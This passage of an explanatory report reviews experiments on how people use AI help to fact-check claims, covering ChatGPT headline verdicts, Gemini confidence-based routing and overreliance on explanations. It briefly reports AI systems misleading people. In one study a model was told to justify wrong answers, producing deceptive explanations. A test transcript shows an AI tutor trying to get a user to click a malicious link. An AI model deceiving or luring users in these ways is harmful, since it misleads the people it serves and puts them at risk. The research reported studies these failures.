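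Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often after reading that they were true. ChatGPT was accurate on false headlines, where accuracy made little difference, but it gave no clear answer on most of the true ones and confirmed only three. If each of those confirmations had worked as well as a human one, average belief in true headlines would have risen by 2.3 points, and the four mislabeled headlines would have cancelled that gain.

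When ChatGPT hedged on true headlines, it did little direct harm, but readers lost the benefit of a confirmation. Hedging on false headlines seems to have been worse. One of the two false headlines it hedged on was that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members. ChatGPT wrote that it could not verify this and that the group would probably face strong condemnation if it were true. A reader could easily take that as a sign that the story was possible. Willingness to share the two headlines also rose by about 10 points, roughly as much as for the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

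These breakdowns were exploratory, and some rest on very few headlines. With hundreds of participants, the estimates for these particular headlines are fairly precise, but two other false headlines might have produced a different result. The most convincing result is the drop in belief in mislabeled true headlines, because it was the largest and later experiments also found people following wrong verdicts. ChatGPT's errors were accidental, unlike the deliberately deceptive headline explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024).

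Forbidding ChatGPT to hedge would not have solved the problem. In 2024 the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same headlines again and allowed it to answer only "true" or "false". It still identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it also called 13 of the 20 true ones false. When they also asked for reasons, it called 12 of the true headlines false.

The comparison with human fact-checks is imperfect. The researchers added that group at the request of the journal's reviewers and collected its data in 2024, a year after the rest. The human fact-checks were always right and opened with a plain verdict, and participants were not told who wrote them. The 18-point gain therefore shows how much accurate, clear fact-checks can help, but provides little evidence about whether people trust humans more than machines.

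More than half of the participants in almost every group also failed an attention check and were dropped. The check required participants to remember an instruction to answer "yes" to a headline claiming that the sky is yellow. Those who remained probably read more carefully than most people scrolling through social media.

### People who asked for a fact-check

In the optional group, about half the participants opened nearly every fact-check and the other half opened only a few. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check believed the headline 29 points more often than people who left it closed.

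This does not mean that the fact-checks made people believe false headlines. The instructions suggested asking ChatGPT when unsure, so people had little reason to click on a story they had already dismissed. Those who clicked probably found the headline more believable to begin with. People were randomly assigned to the optional and control groups, so the fair comparison is between the two whole groups, and their discernment was almost identical. Still, many people said they believed a headline after reading that it was false.

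### What has changed since GPT-3.5

The version of ChatGPT in this experiment is no longer available, and its counts of right, wrong and unsure answers are out of date. Chatbots can now search the web, which makes a large difference for news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer GPT-4o on a small sample of real and fake news items. Given only the headline, GPT-4o declined to judge 71 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. With a web search, the accompanying picture and the best of the three prompts, it judged every item correctly. On a larger set of 55 items, the same system made six mistakes.

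Search therefore removes much of the hedging but not all of the errors, and later experiments confirm that people tend to follow a wrong verdict. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, judge statements with and without a language model's verdicts and explanations. Wrong verdicts misled the workers, who also overestimated how truthful statements were when they saw the model's output. This overestimate fits the headline experiment, where belief rose at least slightly for every kind of headline except the true ones that ChatGPT called false.

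The workers were less confident, however, when relying on the model had led them into a mistake. An organization that pays people to check claims could therefore send low-confidence judgements to a second person. The drop in confidence is less useful to someone checking a claim alone, since the workers' doubts did not stop them from making the mistake.

A model can also help crowd workers by summarizing the evidence. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence*, found that workers who read summaries completed significantly more assessments than workers who read the unsummarized evidence, with about the same accuracy.

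### Blind trust among non-experts

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, first alone and then with a rating of how true the item was. The rating was presented as an AI's, but the researchers had set it. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a short paragraph explaining it. People had written these explanations to represent what a good fact-checking system might produce in the future.

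The ratings raised the crowd workers' accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, while the journalists' accuracy went from 88 to 89 percent. With free-text explanations, the crowd workers were no longer significantly less accurate than the journalists. But only ten journalists were in that group, so the test could have missed a sizable difference.

The supposed AI was wrong about two of the eight items, rating a true story as fake and a fake one as true. With its help, the crowd workers averaged 82 percent, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every rating. They must therefore have rejected at least 28 percent of the wrong ratings, even if they accepted all the right ones. But the researchers had put the errors on stories that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people could notice them. More people would probably have missed less obvious errors.

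Crowd workers and journalists both agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong, but the crowd workers followed its mistakes much more. Highlights and free-text explanations both increased the crowd workers' trust in the AI. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations led to overreliance ("blind trust"), especially among crowd workers.

Each participant saw only two wrong ratings, so the evidence that the explanations misled people is weaker than the evidence that non-experts are more easily misled. In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers, which supports a modest version of the claim that explanations mislead people.

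### When two explanations disagree

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, studied explanations based on different kinds of clues. They had GPT-4o write two short explanations for each claim they took from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The content explanation was based on the claim's wording, with emotional language, for example, treated as a warning sign. The social explanation was based on who had made the claim and where, including the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. Participants did not see an overall verdict, but each explanation gave reasons for judging the claim either true or false.

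In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those without explanations were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who read content explanations and 71 percent for those who read social ones. People who read both were right 85 percent of the time when the explanations agreed, but only 61 percent when the explanations disagreed, which was not significantly better than having no explanation. They still rated the disagreeing pairs as more useful than other people rated a single explanation.

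The second experiment had 231 new participants, who saw the explanations one after the other and judged claims about either COVID-19 or politics. Disagreement was now associated with much lower accuracy.

| Explanations | COVID-19 | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 56% |
| Content, then social that agrees | 74% | 70% |
| Content, then social that disagrees | 32% | 29% |
| Social, then content that agrees | 69% | 78% |
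| Social, then content that disagrees | 35% | 22% |

People shown two explanations that disagreed about whether a claim was true were between 12 and 34 percentage points less accurate than people shown no explanations. Gong and colleagues say the disagreeing explanations failed to improve accuracy, which understates the result, although they left the group without explanations out of their statistical tests. Choosing between the two explanations at random would give 50 percent accuracy, since one of them must be right, but these participants mostly sided with the wrong one.

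The choice of claims may be part of the reason. There were only 24 claims, each with a fixed pair of explanations, so the agreeing and disagreeing pairs belonged to different claims. The claims with disagreeing pairs may have been unusually misleading. The explanations also gave readers little to check. Readers of ChatGPT's two-sided explanations could sometimes see that one side had its facts or logic wrong, but a remark about emotional language or a speaker's record does not establish whether a particular claim is true.

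In written comments, some participants said the explanations strengthened their first impression. Others looked for gaps in the reasoning or gave more weight to the speaker's reputation, and a few said reading both explanations made them less sure.

Agreement between two explanations is not a reliable sign that they are right. In the larger set of claims from which the researchers chose the 24, GPT-4o's final verdict was right for only 44 percent of the claims where its two explanations agreed, compared with 87 percent where they disagreed. The agreeing pairs in the first experiment must have been right much more often than 44 percent of the time, or participants could hardly have reached 85 percent.

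### Judging news alone after help from an AI

Rani and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, tested whether talking to an AI about news makes people better at judging it on their own. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, then discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They ended each session by judging four new items without help. Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by 21 points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the decline was on fake items.

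This is weak evidence that the AI damaged people's skills, because no group did the same tasks without it. Participants may have become bored or tired, particularly because they judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they had talked to the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The results do suggest that people learned little they could use on their own.

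The experiment also cannot show how people respond to a wrong explanation, because Rani and colleagues removed the six items the AI misjudged. When participants' first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and with an AI that was always right, every change was an improvement.

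## Ten kinds of AI help for people checking Gemini's answers

In the experiments on Wikipedia claims and news headlines, people judged every claim, including many that a model could have judged correctly alone. An organization with thousands of claims to check could let an AI judge the ones it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tested this division of labour at Google DeepMind on sentences from Gemini's answers. For the sentences left to people, they compared ten conditions: no help, and nine different selections from an AI's fact-check. The only selection that made people significantly more accurate overall consisted of search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict from the AI.

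### The sentences and the AI checker

The 1,918 sentences come from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They are closer to what people see in everyday use than the deliberately tricky Wikipedia claims are. A typical example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

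The AI checker was Gemini 1.5 Pro, further trained on example fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate factual claims and searched the web for evidence for and against each one. It then selected short quotations from the results, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which kept the AI from inventing quotations, though it could still choose them badly.

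### How fifty attempts produce a confidence score

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded attempts with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. They used the verdict most of these attempts reached as the AI's verdict, and the share of attempts that reached it as the AI's confidence.

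If 33 attempts remain and 20 of them result in "accurate", the verdict on the sentence is "accurate", with a confidence of 20/33, or about 0.61. The confidence is never below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

The score measures how consistently the AI reaches a verdict, not whether the verdict is right. One misleading web page could lead it to the same wrong verdict in all 50 attempts. On these sentences, though, accuracy rose with confidence, and the scores were fairly well calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time.

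The researchers let the AI's verdict stand if its confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise had people judge the sentence. The example in which 20 of 33 attempts agreed would go to people, but if one more attempt had agreed, the confidence would have been 0.64 and the AI's verdict would have stood.

### What people add to a more accurate AI

The AI judged 87.7 percent of all the sentences correctly. For comparison, Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through Prolific to judge the sentences. Participants could research them online but had no help from the AI checker. Their individual judgements were right 75.1 percent of the time. Each sentence received between five and six judgements on average, and the majority was right 80.6 percent of the time, still less often than the AI.

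The order was reversed on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the AI and of the human majority. The figures for the confident sentences can be calculated from the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

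These sentences were harder for people too, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points, while the AI's fell by more than 30. If the AI decides the sentences where its confidence is high and people decide the other 280, the AI gets about 1,513 right and people get about 200 right. The AI would have got 169 of those 280. The combined total is 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3 percent. This is significantly better than the AI alone, but the gain is only about 30 sentences and takes more than a thousand human judgements.

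The 89.3 percent may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so beating it did not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

A bigger limitation is that people never saw the AI's roughly 125 confident mistakes. Even if they had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5 percent.

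### Nine forms of help compared with none

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. People were more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so it was far from obvious that it could help. The experiment had ten separate groups, averaging 72 participants each, and everyone could search the web. In the nine groups with help, the AI's material appeared in a blue box with a warning that it could be misleading, and participants had learned in a tutorial that the AI made mistakes.

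One group saw the AI's search queries and results. Another also saw the evidence, meaning quotations the AI had selected, with links to their sources. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Those that saw the reasoning also saw the evidence and the search results. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, made up of two complete fact-checks with opposite verdicts. The researchers took both from the checker's 50 ordinary attempts, so neither side was deceptive.

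The table covers the 280 uncertain sentences and gives the average accuracy of individuals, not of majorities. Jain and colleagues state some of the percentages. Those marked "about" follow from their regression results and could be off by a percentage point or two.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
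| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict (three groups) | about 70% | about 80% | about 55% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 67% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two-sided explanation | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

The full explanation, with reasoning and a verdict, helped people most when the AI was right, raising accuracy by about 15 points, and harmed them most when the AI was wrong, lowering accuracy by about 16 points. The AI was right about 169 of these sentences and wrong about 111, so a typical person judging all of them would have gained 25 correct answers and lost 18. With evidence alone, the same person would have gained about 13 correct answers on the sentences the AI got right and lost none on the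 others.

Jain and colleagues count a form of help as causing overreliance if, when the AI is wrong, people given that help do significantly worse than people given none. This is a stricter measure than the share of mistakes a person accepts. By this measure, three forms caused overreliance: the verdict with a confidence score and the two full explanations.

The result for showing the verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance, but a bare verdict may still be harmful. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes was nearly the same when people also saw a confidence score, and that result just reached significance.

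The confidence score should have warned participants, because on these sentences it always gave the AI only a roughly 60 percent chance of being right, which is less than their own accuracy without help. Participants who saw the score still did worse on the AI's mistakes than people who never saw its verdict. The score may have helped a little by making people cautious, but the results don't clearly show this. With the full explanation, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was about 45 percent without the score and 46 percent with it.

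This experiment also shows the effect of adding reasons to the AI's verdict, which the comparison of ChatGPT explanations with Wikipedia passages could not. When the AI was wrong, people were right about 55 percent of the time if they saw only its verdict and 45 percent if they also saw its evidence and reasoning. When the AI was right, adding the reasons raised accuracy from about 80 to 86 percent. In both cases, the reasons made people more willing to follow the AI. The drop of about 10 points when the AI was wrong is larger than the five points Kim and colleagues measured, and it is based on several hundred judgements of the AI's mistakes in each group.

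People who saw the two-sided explanation did not overrely on the AI, but the explanation did not help them when the AI was right. Of the groups given help, only this one had lower overall accuracy than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The two fact-checks together were twice as long as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped reading.

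### Why the evidence helped without misleading

A sample fact-check on strawberries and vitamin C suggests how quotations can help people. The AI quoted a web page that put an adult's daily requirement at 40 milligrams and an American government database that listed 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of strawberries. It concluded that strawberries are a good source of the vitamin. It also quoted a scientific article that gave a usual range of 5 to 50 milligrams, but did not mention that figure in its explanation. People would have had to read the quotations to notice that the sources disagreed and decide how much it mattered.

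The verdict in this case was probably right anyway, but the example shows that a poor summary can follow a good search. Jain and colleagues point out that they divided the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so the evidence behind a wrong verdict may often have been accurate and useful. People who saw only the evidence avoided any errors the AI made in later steps.

This also limits the result, which supports showing the evidence only when the AI searches well but reasons badly. If the AI had found only unreliable pages, or had quoted only one side of a dispute, its selection could have misled people even without giving a verdict. The program that checks quotations would not catch this, since a misleading quotation can still match its source word for word.

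Search results without selected evidence made almost no difference. Participants could already search the web, so a list of results saved them little work. It also took longer to get through than any other form of help. The AI seems to have helped mainly by finding the relevant two or three sentences on a long page.

People can also misuse evidence when they already have an answer in mind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *Confirmation Bias* that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. By contrast, people in the evidence-only group at Google DeepMind did not know what the checker had concluded, so they had no verdict to confirm.

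The statistical case for evidence alone is weaker than the table might suggest. Its advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group. Even if none of them worked, there would be a nearly one in five chance of at least one result this strong. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than the full explanation. The two halves of the table together are more convincing, because people with evidence alone did clearly better when the AI was right, and there was no sign that they did worse when it was wrong.

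### Why the best help depends on which sentences people see

People were more accurate with evidence alone than with the full explanation, partly because of how often the AI was wrong about the sentences they were given. Compared with evidence alone, the full explanation raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those differences held for other sentences, the two kinds of help would lead to equal accuracy when the AI was right about 74 percent of the time. The comparison between ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages gave a similar threshold of 70 percent.

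The AI was right about 60.5 percent of the uncertain sentences, well below the threshold, and 87.7 percent of all the sentences, well above it. A team that tested both kinds of help on every sentence might therefore choose the full explanation and then use it on the uncertain sentences, where it does worse. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help worked better than evidence alone at higher levels of confidence. But at those levels the AI was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so there was little reason to involve them.

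### Paying people to be accurate

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus for accuracy, with three new groups. One group had no help, one saw only the evidence, and one saw the full explanation without a confidence score. Participants earned double their hourly pay if they made at least six judgements and got 80 percent of them right.

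Without help, people who could earn the bonus were right about 67.1 percent of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4 percent for people who could not, which suggests that the bonus group tried harder. But when people who could earn the bonus saw the full explanation, they were right about only around 40 percent of these sentences, so the bonus did not keep wrong explanations from misleading them.

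The difference may be because an explanation of a factual sentence is much harder to check than a path through a maze. The 80 percent target was also well above most people's accuracy on these sentences, so some may have decided that they couldn't earn the bonus.

The bonus also narrowed the advantage of evidence. People with evidence scored 72.4 percent and people without help scored 68.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable because the groups with help took part a week after the group without help.

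### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues needed several judgements of each sentence to measure how well the AI and people with evidence performed together. They repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people, allowing anyone from the earlier experiments to take part. The majority judgement was correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining these majority judgements with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3 percent accuracy.

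The earlier figure of 89.3 percent came from people who had no help and, in most cases, less practice. The two-point improvement therefore combines the effects of the evidence and of experience. A third round of experiments separated the two effects by testing four groups of about 470 people at the same time. All four groups came from the same pool of people, who by then had more practice.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Combined accuracy |
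|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeat with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third round, no help | 90.3% |
| Third round, evidence | 90.5% |
| Third round, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Third round, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

With practised people, evidence added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Every combination that divided the work between people and the AI was still more accurate than the AI alone. The highest figure is still 91.3 percent, but it is based on more judgements per sentence than the third-round figures, and majorities are usually more accurate when more people vote.

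Between the second and third rounds, accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent among people working alone. Among those who saw the full explanation, which gave the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, it rose only from about 69 to 70.0 percent. The full explanation had made no significant difference in the second round, but in the third it made people significantly less accurate. Because people had improved while the AI had not, following its advice now hurt their accuracy more.

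Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Some of it may be due to selection, since participants chose whether to come back. If the more careful ones returned more often, average accuracy would have risen even if no one learned anything. Either way, help tested on beginners may not suit the people who end up doing the work.

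### Routing with a newer model

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar conclusion about dividing the work. Online participants classified statements as true or false, sometimes after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The estimate came without an explanation.

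The analysis uses a function *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability *x* that the statement is true. If the probabilities are well calibrated, someone who always follows the AI is right with probability *x* when *x* is above one half, and 1 − *x* when it is below. The AI should decide alone wherever this accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*). Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, and people who see that number are right 88 percent of the time. Asking them then lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

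Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V* in one experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and tested those predictions in a second experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest with the AI's estimate in view. Leaving out the estimate made a negligible difference. Similarly, evidence made little difference to the practised participants at Google DeepMind.

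People in this experiment relied on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it, and they did not mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement. This is consistent with the overreliance in the Gemini experiment, where participants saw only statements that the AI was unsure about. Most of the harm in that experiment also came with a written explanation, which may be more persuasive than a number.

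The division of labour also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would receive a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and overall accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. This projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the older one's. The checker at Google DeepMind was built on a model from 2024, so the two points that people added there may also be hard to reproduce today.

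### Showing the model's two best answers

Fact-checking might simply be a task where combining people and AI works well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on questions about facts, science, logic and long stories. They also had people read transcripts and decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Rishub Jain, who co-led the Gemini experiments, directed the project. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people answered the questions without its help.

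On the 952 questions used for the final test, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and the human majority 49.9 percent. Giving people some of the questions raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect division of the work would have reached about 78 percent. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to those questions, and on the transcripts it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

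Results were somewhat better on factual questions that required a web search, where the combination scored 88.3 percent and the AI alone 86.7 percent. This is the same 1.6-point gain as in the first round of the Gemini experiment, but with 180 questions it amounts to three more correct answers.

Xu and colleagues then tested a new form of help on 122 questions the AI was especially unsure about. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Both answers could be wrong, unlike the two sides of a two-sided explanation.

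| What people saw | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points | +9.9 points |

The 17.4-point gain is significant, but the 5.3-point gain is not. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. It would not count as overreliance by the Gemini experiment's measure, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help. The suggestions seem to have helped less when the AI was wrong, but this is uncertain, because a rough test of the difference between the two gains gives a p-value of about 0.09.

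What participants did with the suggestions is better evidence of overreliance. They adopted one 77 percent of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for those who rejected both. Some of this gap may exist because people who already knew the answer were more likely to reject the suggestions.

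The effect of the suggestions also varied by type of question, which the average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues looked for questions that most people answered correctly alone but most got wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. They found 15, eight of them factual. A correct suggestion changed the majority answer from wrong to right on only one factual question. For questions about long stories, the suggestions misled the majority once and corrected it ten times.

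A reader who has the story can look for the passage that supports a suggested answer. Checking an answer to a factual question requires a new search, and Xu and colleagues observed that people tended to use suggestions as a shortcut when the work was tedious. This part of the analysis included only 30 factual questions, so the contrast between story and factual questions is suggestive at best.

For factual questions, it may work better to have people answer only part of each question. In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into steps, gave people the steps on which it had low confidence, and assembled the final answer itself. This produced correct answers to 11 of the 20 factual questions in the test, compared with nine for the majority vote of unaided people and six for the AI. The method failed completely on the suspicious transcripts. In one, an AI tutor had tried to get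 a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

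## Explanations with and without the evidence beside them

In the Gemini experiment, people judged the AI's mistakes better when they saw only its evidence than when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. Two 2026 experiments on how evidence and explanations work together seem to conflict. Researchers in Australia found that people who read an explanation instead of the source text accepted about 60 percent of wrong answers, compared with about 26 percent for those who had the source text. Researchers in Copenhagen let everyone open the evidence in the same window, and found no significant difference between people who also had an explanation and those who didn't.

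The two teams made different comparisons, which accounts for some of the conflict. The Australian researchers replaced the source text with the explanation, while the Copenhagen researchers added the explanation to the evidence.

### Checking answers about threatened animals

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied a task that is becoming common in research and law, in which an AI fills in a table of details from a document and a person checks each entry. They used three articles about threatened animals from *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, filled in five fields for each article: the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

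All 15 answers were right, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. One article described a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, and the wrong answer put the study in Alberta, Canada. Other errors were harder to spot. The same article reported that leaving food for predators had cut attacks on nests from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong answer also mentioned the food, but gave its effects as a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings. About 30 percent of the answers shown were wrong, so each person saw four or five of these.

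The 162 participants, recruited through Prolific, formed three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search program ranked highest for sharing relevant words with the answer. The third saw only an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B. Everyone marked each answer correct or incorrect.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Time per answer |
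|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds |

People with explanations were the fastest, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08). But they accepted 86.5 percent of the answers when only 70 percent were right, so they must have accepted many wrong ones. A company that measured only speed and accuracy could miss this and might well choose the explanation.

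### How many wrong answers people accepted

The two percentages in the table are enough to estimate how many. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accepted. With 70 percent of the answers right and 30 percent wrong:

- acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*
- accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *r* and leaves 0.6*w* − 0.3, so *w* = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy)/0.6. For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808)/0.6, or about 0.60.

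| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 6 right answers rejected, 8 wrong ones accepted |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 11 right answers rejected, 6 wrong ones accepted |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1 right answer rejected, 18 wrong ones accepted |

The estimates assume that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The true share may have differed slightly because the researchers dropped some responses, but this matters little for the main result. The estimated share of wrong answers that the explanation group accepted would be 61 percent if 25 percent of the answers were wrong, and 58 percent if 35 percent were wrong.

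The estimates also fit the results Irons and colleagues report for the wrong answers alone, where explanation readers scored 1.18 standard deviations below article readers and 1.78 below passage readers. Dividing the estimated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points by these figures gives standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points, which are plausible for scores based on four or five answers each.

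The groups made similar numbers of errors, but nearly all of the explanation group's errors were wrong answers that checkers accepted. This matters to anyone who uses the finished table, because an accepted wrong answer stays in it, while someone can look up a rejected right answer again. About one in five of the answers accepted by the explanation group were wrong, compared with about one in nine for the article group and one in eleven for the passage group.

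Which kind of help gives the highest accuracy again depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept behaving as they did here, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than passages once more than about 74 percent of the AI's answers were right, and to higher accuracy than the full article above about 82 percent. The 74 percent figure is close to the thresholds of 70 and 74 percent from the ChatGPT and Gemini experiments, but all three are rough estimates, so the agreement is partly luck.

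The harm occurred mainly with the more complicated answers. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups for the location and the technology, which were short and specific. For the lists and summaries, explanation readers were significantly less accurate than article readers and accepted far more answers, while passage readers accepted fewer than article readers did. Irons and colleagues suggest that three paragraphs sometimes left out part of what people needed to confirm a long answer, and that people rejected it when in doubt. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its results are tentative.

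### An explainer that was told to agree

The 60 percent figure does not measure how people would respond to an honest attempt at checking. The researchers gave GPT-OSS 20B the article and the answer and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. The explanations of wrong answers were therefore mostly deceptive. But participants read in the instructions that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not.

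Someone who believes that a second AI has independently checked an answer has good reason to accept it. The model had the article, so it would probably have caught many of the errors if it had received the instructions that participants thought it had. The experiment is closer to a test of a checking tool that is biased towards approval. Such tools could easily exist, because a developer who asks a model to "explain this answer" is asking it to justify the answer, not check it.

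For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was incorrect instead of defending it as instructed, and the researchers kept these explanations in the experiment. They do not say how many there were, but any number would mean that the 60 percent acceptance rate understates how persuasive the other explanations were. For example, if the model refused to defend a quarter of the wrong answers and everyone who read those refusals rejected the answer, people would have accepted about 79 percent of the wrong answers it did defend. The refusals may also be why explanations did no harm on the short answers, since a wrong short answer, such as Alberta for a study that took place in Scotland, is hard to defend.

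Participants rated the explanations, the passages and the article about equally trustworthy. But they trusted the AI that had filled in the table more if they had read explanations (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than if they had read the article (4.1) or the passages (4.3), even though the table was equally accurate for everyone. Reading explanations supporting the AI's answers seems to have increased people's trust in the AI.

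### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen showed 208 participants eight claims each that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and a score for how certain the model was. Below the verdict, participants could open two boxes containing the web page excerpts that the model had used as evidence.

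A third of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict, which quoted or summarized the evidence. Another third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which described where the evidence supported or contradicted the claim and how this affected the score. The rest saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score. The model was wrong about four of the eight claims.

People imagined that their job was to publish assessments, and chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. They did not judge whether the claims were true.

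| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups made the best choice between 68 and 70 percent of the time, if the best choice is to use right verdicts and do more research on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the Copenhagen researchers, includes a later version of the paper with a separate test of the wrong verdicts. In that test, the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.31).

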